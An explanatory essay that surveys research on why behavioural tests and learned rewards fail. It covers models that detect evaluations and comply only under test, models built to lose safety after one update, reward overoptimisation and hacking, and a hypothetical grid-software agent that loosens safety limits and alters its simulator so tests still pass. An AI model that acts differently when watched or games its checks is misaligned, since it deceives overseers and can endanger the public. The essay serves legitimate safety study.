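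Someone could plant a password of this kind in a model, but there is no obvious reason why ordinary training on human comparisons would create one. Srivastava accepts that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. A more ordinary danger is that tests leave out a whole group of users, which can happen without malice or cryptography.

### Systems that can recognise a test

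*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers systems that can detect signs, even unreliable ones, that they are being tested. For example, test prompts might be shorter or tidier than real ones. If the policy is flexible enough to respond to these signs, passing a finite set of tests shows only that the system belongs to a group of possible systems that comply under test conditions. These systems may differ in their values and in how they behave elsewhere.

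In the cake example, the machine could at least predict what the woman would do, but here the tester doesn't know what the system will do outside the test.

A system may respond to signs of a test either by accident, because its training fitted it too closely to the kind of prompts that tests contain, or because it pursues different objectives in different settings. Santos-Grueiro points out that the two cases look the same during the test, so the result applies to both. Making tests more like real use should help in both cases, but only to the extent that it removes the signs.

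Santos-Grueiro showed that such systems can exist by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, with ordinary supervised learning. The model complied perfectly when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when prompts with the same meaning lacked that signal. Standard training can therefore produce such a model when somebody sets out to make one, but the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens unintentionally. Behavioural tests can still find failures and show how a system behaves under the tested conditions, so Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that they are useless.

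### After an update

A test result applies to the tested version of a model. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) ask what it can show about the next version. They call a model aligned if it never gives any of a specified set of forbidden responses, and robust to an update if it stays aligned after one training step on a given set of data.

An aligned model may fail to be robust to updates, and no black-box test of the current model can certify that it is, even with unlimited queries. These results have been proved, under mild conditions, for any set of forbidden responses and any update data, including data unrelated to those responses.

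Networks with different parameters can give identical outputs but react differently to training. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ gives the same outputs with $a=b=1$ as with $a=10$ and $b=0.1$. But how much training changes each parameter depends on the size of the other. An update that lowers the product from 1 to 0.998 when both parameters are 1 will lower it to about 0.9 when they are 10 and 0.1.

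Bakman and colleagues also tested two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained a second version of each to behave well before an update and badly after it. The update was a single training step on harmless data, either 32 general instructions or a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of replies to harmful requests that another language model judged safe. The requests came from AdvBench, a standard safety test.

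| Model | Before the update | After general instructions | After mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Llama, trained to be fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, trained to be fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 85.3% |

Before the update, nobody could have identified the fragile models from their scores, and the fragile Mistral looked safer than the original. After a training step on general instructions, the fragile models failed almost completely, while the original Llama barely changed. Bakman and colleagues describe both originals as stable, but the original Mistral fell from 85.2% to 78.6% on 500 requests, which is probably more than chance.

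They leave open whether anything this extreme arises in ordinary training. They think milder forms may, such as a failure after several harmless updates, and cite Xie and colleagues (2025), who found that overfitting a model on as few as ten harmless examples could break its safety training. The experiment is therefore a good reason to test a model again after every update, but little reason to think that most models are one update away from disaster.

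### When a theorem's assumptions stop holding

The regret bound of Zhu and colleagues depends on coverage. If users ask questions on which the old comparisons have little bearing, the theorem still holds but no longer supports any useful claim about the deployed system.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate show where the assurance ends for rewards inferred from behaviour. They begin with a favourable case, in which the person follows the Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy model, the learner assumes the right model, and it has unlimited data. The learned reward function then ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the person was acting, so the remaining ambiguity does no harm there.

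The ambiguity can become harmful in another environment. Suppose a woman can walk to work, which is worth 3 to her, or take a bus that gets her there early half the time and late half the time. Her choices show that the bus is worth 4 to her on average, but not how much arriving early or late is worth, because several pairs of values average 4.

| Reward for arriving early | Reward for arriving late | Value of the bus when it is early 50% of the time | Value when it is early 90% of the time |
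|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | 4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −2 | 10 | 4 | −0.8 |

Under the old timetable, the bus scores highest on all three reward functions. The company then improves the service so that the bus is early 90% of the time. The bus still scores highest on two of the functions, but walking now scores highest on the third. The learner made no mistake about the woman or the old timetable, and more observations of the same journey would not have helped.

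The general theorem covers any human model whose predictions depend only on the average reward over an action's possible results, which includes all three standard models. If the chances of moving from one state to another change in the new environment, even slightly and in a single state, then the reward functions that fit the person's old behaviour include pairs that are arbitrarily close to opposites in the new environment. Skalse and Abate prove the same for a change in the discount rate, provided that actions have some effect. In the earlier results about slippery floors and discounting, the learner had false beliefs, but here its beliefs were correct when it learned.

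This is a worst case, as it was for the walk home. A smaller change causes the same failure only if the learned rewards are stranger. If the bus starts to run early 51% of the time, the learned reward function leads to walking only if it gives arriving late over 100 points more than arriving early.

One remedy is to learn from more than one environment, as Amin and Singh showed for rational people. If the learner also observes her under the new timetable and finds that the bus is now worth 8.8 to her, only rewards of 10 and −2 fit both averages. Another remedy is to limit which reward functions the learner considers. Skalse and Abate describe how a guarantee could then hold with high probability if the true reward function is probably simple, the learner looks for simple ones, and the learning method is reliable for all simple ones. The guarantee would then cover people whose values are simple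 in the chosen sense, rather than every possible person.

### Noticing the failure and responding to it

People can detect a fall in agreement by collecting fresh judgements in the new situation, and a large fall takes few judgements to detect. If agreement has dropped from 75% to 57%, 50 new comparisons will show a statistically significant drop nearly nine times in ten. If it has dropped only to 72%, detecting the drop as reliably takes roughly 1,700 comparisons. Somebody still has to suspect a change before running this check, and a held-out score doesn't show which conditions have to stay the same for it to apply.

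A theorem comes with a list of assumptions. An engineer who knows that a learned reward function depends on the timetable also knows to check the function when the timetable changes. But no measurement gets worse when an assumption fails, so developers will notice the failure only if they check the list. Some assumptions are easy to check. In the setting of Zhu and colleagues, developers can calculate whether the old comparisons cover the features of new replies before anyone judges those replies. To check whether new users still choose as the human model predicts, developers need fresh human choices, the same evidence that a test of agreement uses.

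The obvious response is to test a wider range of conditions, which works well for those that somebody has thought of. In the crisis-line example, the tester needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one distressed user. If the developers raise the share of distressed users in the test to one in a hundred, about 300 are enough. They would need many more than one such conversation to judge how well the assistant handles distressed users, but they would know which kind of conversation to examine.

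Developers can also make a trial update and test the result, because they have the model's parameters and so the black-box theorem does not limit them. But the trial has to resemble the real update. If they had updated the fragile Llama on only mathematics problems, its safety score would have been 92.3% and they might well have approved it. Customers who fine-tune a model also create versions that its original developers never see.

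Monitoring real use can reveal conditions that nobody thought of. It works best when the condition is common, which is also when Srivastava's bound for random testing is largest. If half of the conversations involve distressed users, a reviewer who reads ten at random will almost certainly find one. But some users will already have received bad replies by then, and the reviewer has to recognise those replies as bad. Monitoring is least useful for rare, irreversible failures.

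Developers might instead have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty and request help when that uncertainty is high. Tian and colleagues doubt that this can replace examples of failure. Estimating how often a reward model approves failures is extremely hard with only examples of success.

Another response is to look inside the model, which removes a restriction that all the black-box results depend on. Anyone who can read the parameters can immediately tell the tiny network with $a=b=1$ from the one with $a=10$ and $b=0.1$. In a large network, it is much harder to tell which differences matter. Srivastava analyses the use of a probe, a detector that examines a model's internal state and flags cases where the condition is active, but the analysis also gives the inspector samples from real use. A tester who had such samples and could grade the model's replies would not need a probe,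 since about 740 graded replies are enough to estimate the average loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A probe would be more useful if people couldn't grade the replies reliably. But the inspector has to know how often the probe makes mistakes, and measuring this requires examples of the condition, which developers won't have if it never came up in their tests.

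## What happens when a system optimises the learned values

Suppose a reward model is right about 99% of an assistant's ordinary answers but gives its top score to the other 1%, which are bad. On random pairs of answers it agrees with people about 98% of the time, because it goes wrong only when a pair contains a bad answer. The developers then use the reward model for best-of-$n$ sampling. It picks a bad answer whenever the $n$ answers include one, and the probability of that is

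$$1-0.99^n$$

Choosing among more answers also does some good. Suppose good answers have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reward model ranks them correctly, and a bad answer has a true reward of −1.

| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking a bad one | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.75 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.46 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.27 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | −1.00 |

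True reward is highest when the developers choose from six answers. By 30, they would do better not to choose at all, although the average proxy score is still rising. This is called overoptimisation. The reward model is the same in every row, so it would score 98% on a held-out test throughout.

### Measuring the decline

Measuring overoptimisation in a real system requires the true reward of a very large number of replies, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a gold reward model in place of human judges. This model came from the InstructGPT project and had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of replies, set aside a tenth of the comparisons for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters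 on the rest. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the base policy, and count the base policy's gold score as zero. Two formulas fitted the results:

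$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

A higher $\alpha$ means that true reward rises faster at first, and a higher $\beta$ means that the gains wear off sooner. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, true reward under best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at $d=2.5$, and the gains are gone by $d=5$. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the peak in this example comes at about 1,400 replies. With reinforcement learning, true reward declines more gently, and the gains last until $d$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

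Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$. They then ran the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$, and the formula accurately predicted the new results. The formula therefore extrapolates beyond the data used to choose it, at least in this setting.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so people could safely optimise harder against them. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of size or amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. If they are right, a held-out test gives some information about how a proxy will behave when optimised, but doesn't show where the peak is.

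The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, though the larger policy gained less because it started out better.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given divergence, but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement, so a limit that is safe for one method may be too loose or too strict for another. A policy can also move far from the base policy in ways unrelated to reward, or change its behaviour substantially through a small, targeted shift.

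Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They draw this conclusion because random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and the noise varies as much as the true reward does. A reply that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average. The real improvement is half the improvement in the score, but replies with higher scores are still better on average.

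The gold model is also a convenient but imperfect stand-in for people. It may make some of the same mistakes as the proxies, since they are all similar reward models. Its labels also always match its own scores, whereas a human rater may choose an answer that only looks right. The experiment therefore leaves out the overoptimisation that arises when raters' choices don't match what they actually prefer.

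### Good test scores and bad policies

Developers can also train a policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best-known method of this kind, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimisation still occurs without a separate reward model.

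Researchers trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, each with seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than one from the original data set. As the models moved further away, the share of summaries judged better rose and then fell. Where the limits were loose, the best results often came after only a quarter of the training data, and further training made the summaries worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with about half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence.

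The two studies differ on the effect of policy size. In the later study, the smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest did so much less, and hardly at all with one of the methods. A likely reason is that these methods use a single network as both the policy and the reward model, so a smaller policy also means a cruder model of what people want. The smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. But when Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length, the decline remained and may have got worse, so length was not the only problem.

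These methods still imply a reward for every reply, which can be calculated with the formula given earlier that compares a policy with its base policy. The researchers checked how often this implied reward agreed with the recorded preferences. For two of the three methods, this accuracy had little or no relation to the quality of the summaries. The third showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and the relation disappeared among models of the same size.

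In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2023) found the same gap in simulated control tasks. The rewards they learned from preferences had very low error on test comparisons, yet policies trained on those rewards performed poorly. Irrelevant features that correlated with good behaviour made the problem worse, as did noisy preferences and information the learner could not observe. Optimisation drove the policies into situations outside the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward low. Unlike Rafailov and colleagues, they could calculate the true reward exactly, so a mistaken judge cannot explain the result.

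### Rewards that nobody could exploit

All these proxies failed in practice, which leaves open whether a better one could be immune. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what immunity would mean. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected proxy reward and true reward of policy $\pi$. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

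$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

so that a change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement and is really a loss. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no amount of optimisation can do harm by raising it.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, provided that whether the robot cleans each room is not left to chance. It misses some improvements because it ignores the kitchen, but it never scores a worse outcome above a better one.

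The proxy is safe for the eight definite plans, but it becomes unsafe once the robot can choose among them at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy 0.6 and the second 0, but the owner gets 0.6 from the first and 1 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is indifferent between all policies. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, so each reward function has a direction of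 steepest improvement in the space of visit frequencies, unless it is indifferent between all policies. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small change in visit frequencies raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and a robot that may use any random policy can make that change.

Considering only policies that are close to the best, or only policies that are nearly certain about each action, doesn't help because the same step is possible within those sets. But if the policies form a finite list and don't all behave alike, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Language models choose words at random from a continuous range of probabilities, so the impossibility result applies to them.

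This rules out perfect safety, which developers don't necessarily need. A proxy counts as hackable even if the worst possible loss is tiny, or if the only disagreement concerns a very good policy with a low proxy score, which training would probably never reach. Skalse and colleagues accept that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. The STARC bound described earlier partly addresses this by limiting the possible loss when the two reward functions are close. Skalse and colleagues still conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" in general. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking that policy before release.

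### Rare but enormous errors

If the proxy can't be perfect, a KL penalty might at least keep the policy among replies where the errors are small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether this works depends on how common very large errors are. They write the proxy reward of a reply as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is its true reward and $X$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every $t>0$,

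$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty$$

An error has heavy tails if the chance that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Incomes and earthquakes are familiar examples, whereas a bell curve has light tails.

Their first theorem is that with a heavy-tailed proxy reward, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy in KL divergence. It does this by slightly raising the probability of enormous errors. The resulting KL divergence is roughly the new probability of those errors multiplied by the logarithm of how many times more common they have become. If the errors are large enough, even a very small probability is enough to raise the average.

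A policy can raise its average proxy reward by about 10 by making errors larger than 100 happen 10% of the time, or errors larger than 1,000 happen 1% of the time, and so on. The table compares the penalty for doing this when the original chance of an error above $x$ is $x^{-3}$ (heavy-tailed) and when it is $e^{-x}$ (light-tailed).

| Errors that the policy seeks | New probability | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
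|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make the KL penalty arbitrarily small by exploiting rarer and larger errors. With the light tail, these errors were so improbable at the start that the same gain always incurs a penalty of about 10. The penalty therefore restrains a policy that exploits light-tailed errors, but a policy can exploit heavy-tailed errors and avoid nearly all of the penalty.

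This does not improve the true reward. If $V$ has light tails, a policy very close to the base policy must have nearly the same average true reward. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name overstates the theorem, which shows that the policy ends up with an excellent score but is about as useful as it was before training. The theorem does not establish whether the rare strange replies are also dangerous.

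A more encouraging theorem covers the opposite case. If the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and both have light tails, and $V$ has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit. Independence is essential. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is right on average for replies of every quality, and its errors have light tails, but it errs only on middling replies. Because those errors are spread more widely than true quality, almost all of the highest scores go to middling replies with errors that happen to raise their scores, so selecting for ever higher scores never gets beyond middling quality.

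To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two openly available reward models, one built on a 1.4-billion-parameter network and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify, but random text is also less like real use than the chat model's text.

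Samples can miss the extremes, so they also searched for text that Starling would score very highly. The best text they found was so improbable under the chat model that using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A policy could gain far more reward with the same divergence by choosing its higher-scoring ordinary replies.

This suggests light tails, though only in two models and with a search that covered a tiny part of the possible texts. But light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, since whatever earns a reply an undeserved score may also make it worse. They don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy tails. Either way, they conclude that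 the KL penalty cannot by itself explain the success of RLHF so far.

Developers can remove heavy tails by capping the reward. But if the true reward also has heavy tails, as a trading system's profits do, a cap would teach the system to ignore its largest gains and losses. Developers can also replace KL with chi-squared divergence, which penalises a system much more heavily for making rare replies common.

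### Very capable agents with a fixed objective

In these examples, the worst that a policy does is write a bad reply. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask what happens if a much more capable agent optimises a fixed objective in the wider world. They consider consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. Such objectives are attractive because people can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The argument does not cover objectives that score actions directly, for instance by how closely they match what a person would do.

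Catastrophe is defined by comparing the agent with two others that know nothing about what people want. The first also knows nothing about its environment, like a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The best true reward that such an agent can expect is called the contemporary value. The second understands its environment perfectly but maximises a reward function unrelated to human preferences. The best true reward it can expect is called the primordial value. This should be far lower than the contemporary value, because an agent with great power and an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two values.

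The main theorem says how much a learned reward $\hat r$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$ to avoid this. The amount is their mutual information, $I(r^*;\hat r)$, which is measured in bits. Call the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in, the outcome's attainability, and let $p$ be the highest attainability of any outcome. If the agent's expected performance is at least $V^\dagger$, then

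$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac1p\left(V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right)$$

where $q$ is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that the second agent obtains.

Suppose $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.001, so the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a billion, the learned reward must contain at least 4 billion bits about people's preferences. Each comparison between two outcomes chosen without regard to those preferences supplies at most one bit, so people would need to make at least 4 billion comparisons. Gao and colleagues' experiment used 100,000.

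Most of that number comes from not knowing which outcomes the agent can attain. Any single good outcome we describe to the agent will probably turn out to be impossible, so the learned reward has to rank a good outcome above the other possibilities the agent finds, whatever they are. This amounts to a contingency plan with about a billion entries. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These are guesses about scale, but if they are anywhere near right, the plan would be far larger than all the text people have ever written.

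They imagine an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The agent now scores better on its objective, but the risk of a huge blackout has risen. They argue that an engineer who foresaw this could easily forbid it, but that there are too many such possibilities to foresee. An incompetent agent would be much safer, because it could hardly get a software change accepted.

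The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is a very strong condition, and people's preferences clearly don't meet it. For example, someone who hates blackouts on Mondays also hates them on Tuesdays. A second theorem therefore groups outcomes that have the same true reward and requires independence only between groups. The same formula holds, but $p$ is now the highest chance that an agent could reach some outcome in a given group.

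Whether this rescues learned values depends on how large the groups are. If people care mainly about a few broad features of the world, a capable agent can probably reach some outcome in almost any group. With $p$ at one half, the bound in the example falls from 4 billion bits to 8. Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, in which case grouping them leaves $p$ almost unchanged. They call their version of this assumption extreme and leave other kinds of generalisation to later work. The main disagreement seems to be about whether values generalise well from a modest number of examples. Somebody who thinks they do has little reason to accept the impractical numbers, and the proof can't settle the question.

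The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can bring about, that the agent knows its environment fully, and that it finds the best policy for an objective that never changes. Developers usually stop training well before the model reaches the best policy, and then fix its parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it, although it might behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such a system is safe to future research.

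Even under these conditions, limiting an agent's capability can still make it safe and useful. One way to do this is to have the agent maximise the learned reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. If those policies aren't all equally good, then however few bits people can supply, some combination of learned reward and penalty strength lets the agent do better than the contemporary value. The theorem shows that a safe and useful setting exists, much as the table at the start of this section has a best number of answers to choose from, but it doesn't provide a way to find the right penalty strength.

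Their choice of baselines also helps define catastrophic performance. Regret compares a system with the best possible one, so it can't distinguish a system that fails to cure a disease from one that spreads it. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), the same researchers, use two reference points instead. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a Minecraft world with every block placed at random. Performance is catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if it loses at least a fraction $\eta$ of the difference between these two values. In one small simulated world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that lowers the value to 3.9 has undone half of what people had or were about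 to build. A robot that knocks over a vase would also fall below the baseline, but only slightly.

### Proof, agreement and fresh feedback

Optimisation poses the greatest difficulty for someone who trusts learned values because of their held-out agreement. An imperfect agreement score isn't enough by itself to determine how hard a system can safely search. But the obvious remedy is also empirical. Developers can ask people to judge the optimised policy's answers at several stages of training, and stop when the judgements get worse. In the opening example, 63% of the answers are bad at $n=100$, so a rater would notice within a few minutes.

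The repair works less well for rare errors. If a policy exploits its reward model in one reply out of 100,000, as in the last row of the table on tails, a rater who reads 1,000 replies has a 1% chance of seeing it. Missing the error may be tolerable if the reply is gibberish but intolerable if it is an instruction to a power station.

Theorems about regret have an advantage under optimisation because many of them hold for whatever policy the search produces. The STARC bound covers every policy change that raises the proxy reward, and Zhu and colleagues' cautious policy guards against high scores on unfamiliar replies. A harder search does not weaken either bound, as long as the assumptions hold. A KL penalty, however, guarantees little unless developers know the tails of the error and how the error depends on true reward. They can only estimate these from samples, which rarely contain the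 extreme values that matter most.

The negative results depend on assumptions too, and a fixed learned reward is common to nearly all of them. In practice developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest replies and train a new reward model. This was what prevented the endless volleys in Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers divide the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, true reward rises by

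$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.4$ and $d=10$, optimising against a single reward model gives a true reward of about 0.8, down from a peak of 1.8. Four rounds, each with a new reward model, would give about 6.3. This estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. It must fail at some point, because otherwise developers could get unlimited reward by making the rounds ever shorter. Gao and colleagues did not test the estimate. New reward models also would not remove the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise.

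Marklund and colleagues also regard continual feedback as a promising way to avoid catastrophe, because the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and people could correct it as they watch. They have not proved when this would work. It can work only if people recognise the bad behaviour when they see it and can still undo the first example they see.

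## How measured agreement can be turned into a bound

A theorem can take measured agreement as one of its assumptions. Researchers measure how closely a learned reward tracks the true one in ordinary behaviour, then calculate how much optimisation that agreement justifies.

### From a correlation to a guaranteed gain

People choose a proxy because it tracks what they care about in familiar situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this by calling a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The paper defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

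In one of the paper's simulations, the true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated when people drive normally. A few automated cars trained on the proxy learned to block the slip roads onto a motorway. Traffic already on the motorway moved faster, which raised the average, while the cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so the problem did not show up in the correlation under normal driving.

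The bound therefore depends on how far the new policy moves from the base policy. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in situation $s$, with later steps discounted. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

It is zero for identical policies. It is 99 if the new policy always gives one reply that the base policy gave one time in a hundred, while the KL divergence in that case is only 4.6.

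The derivation is short. Let $\tilde Z$ and $Z$ be the proxy and true reward, each measured in standard deviations from its average under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for is $e=\tilde Z-rZ$. Under the base policy, $e$ has an average of zero and a variance of $1-2r^2+r^2=1-r^2$. Its average under the new policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]=\sum(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{base}})\,e\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum\mu_{\text{base}}\,e^2}\;\sqrt{\sum\frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{base}})^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}}}=\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

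The inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on sums of products. Putting $\tilde Z-rZ$ back in place of $e$ and rearranging gives the main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues:

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations. Suppose $r$ is 0.9. If a policy raises the proxy by 1.5 with a divergence of 4, its true gain is at least $(1.5-0.436\times2)/0.9$, or about 0.7. Choosing the best of ten replies produces roughly this proxy gain and divergence when proxy scores follow a bell curve. If a policy raises the proxy by 3 with a divergence of 100, the formula gives about −1.5, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement, and the policy may be much worse than the base policy.

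We can apply the bound to the earlier reward model, which scores 99% of answers correctly and gives the other 1% its top score. If the 99% are good answers with true rewards between 0 and 1, and the 1% are bad answers that the model scores at 1 but are really worth −1, the model's scores have a correlation of about 0.80 with the true reward.

| Answers to choose from | Proxy gain | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
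|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.3 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 4.3 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 1.62 | 14.2 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The theorem guarantees an improvement for up to 13 answers, and the actual reward stays above its starting level for up to 27. The guarantee is conservative, but developers who know $r$ can calculate it before anyone judges an answer from the new policy.

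### What the penalty did in experiments

The theorem suggests training a policy to maximise the proxy minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a weaker penalty the closer $r$ is to 1. This divergence compares situations as well as actions, whereas the usual penalty in RLHF compares only actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but over many steps the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty based only on actions fails to guarantee an improvement in tasks with many steps. For a chatbot that gives one reply to each prompt, the two measures are equivalent.

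They tested several penalties in five environments. Besides traffic and insulin, there was a simulated pandemic in which the proxy omitted the political cost of lockdowns, a small grid world in which a robot could stand in a sprinkler where all the tomatoes appeared watered, and a language model with a gold reward model as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
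|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

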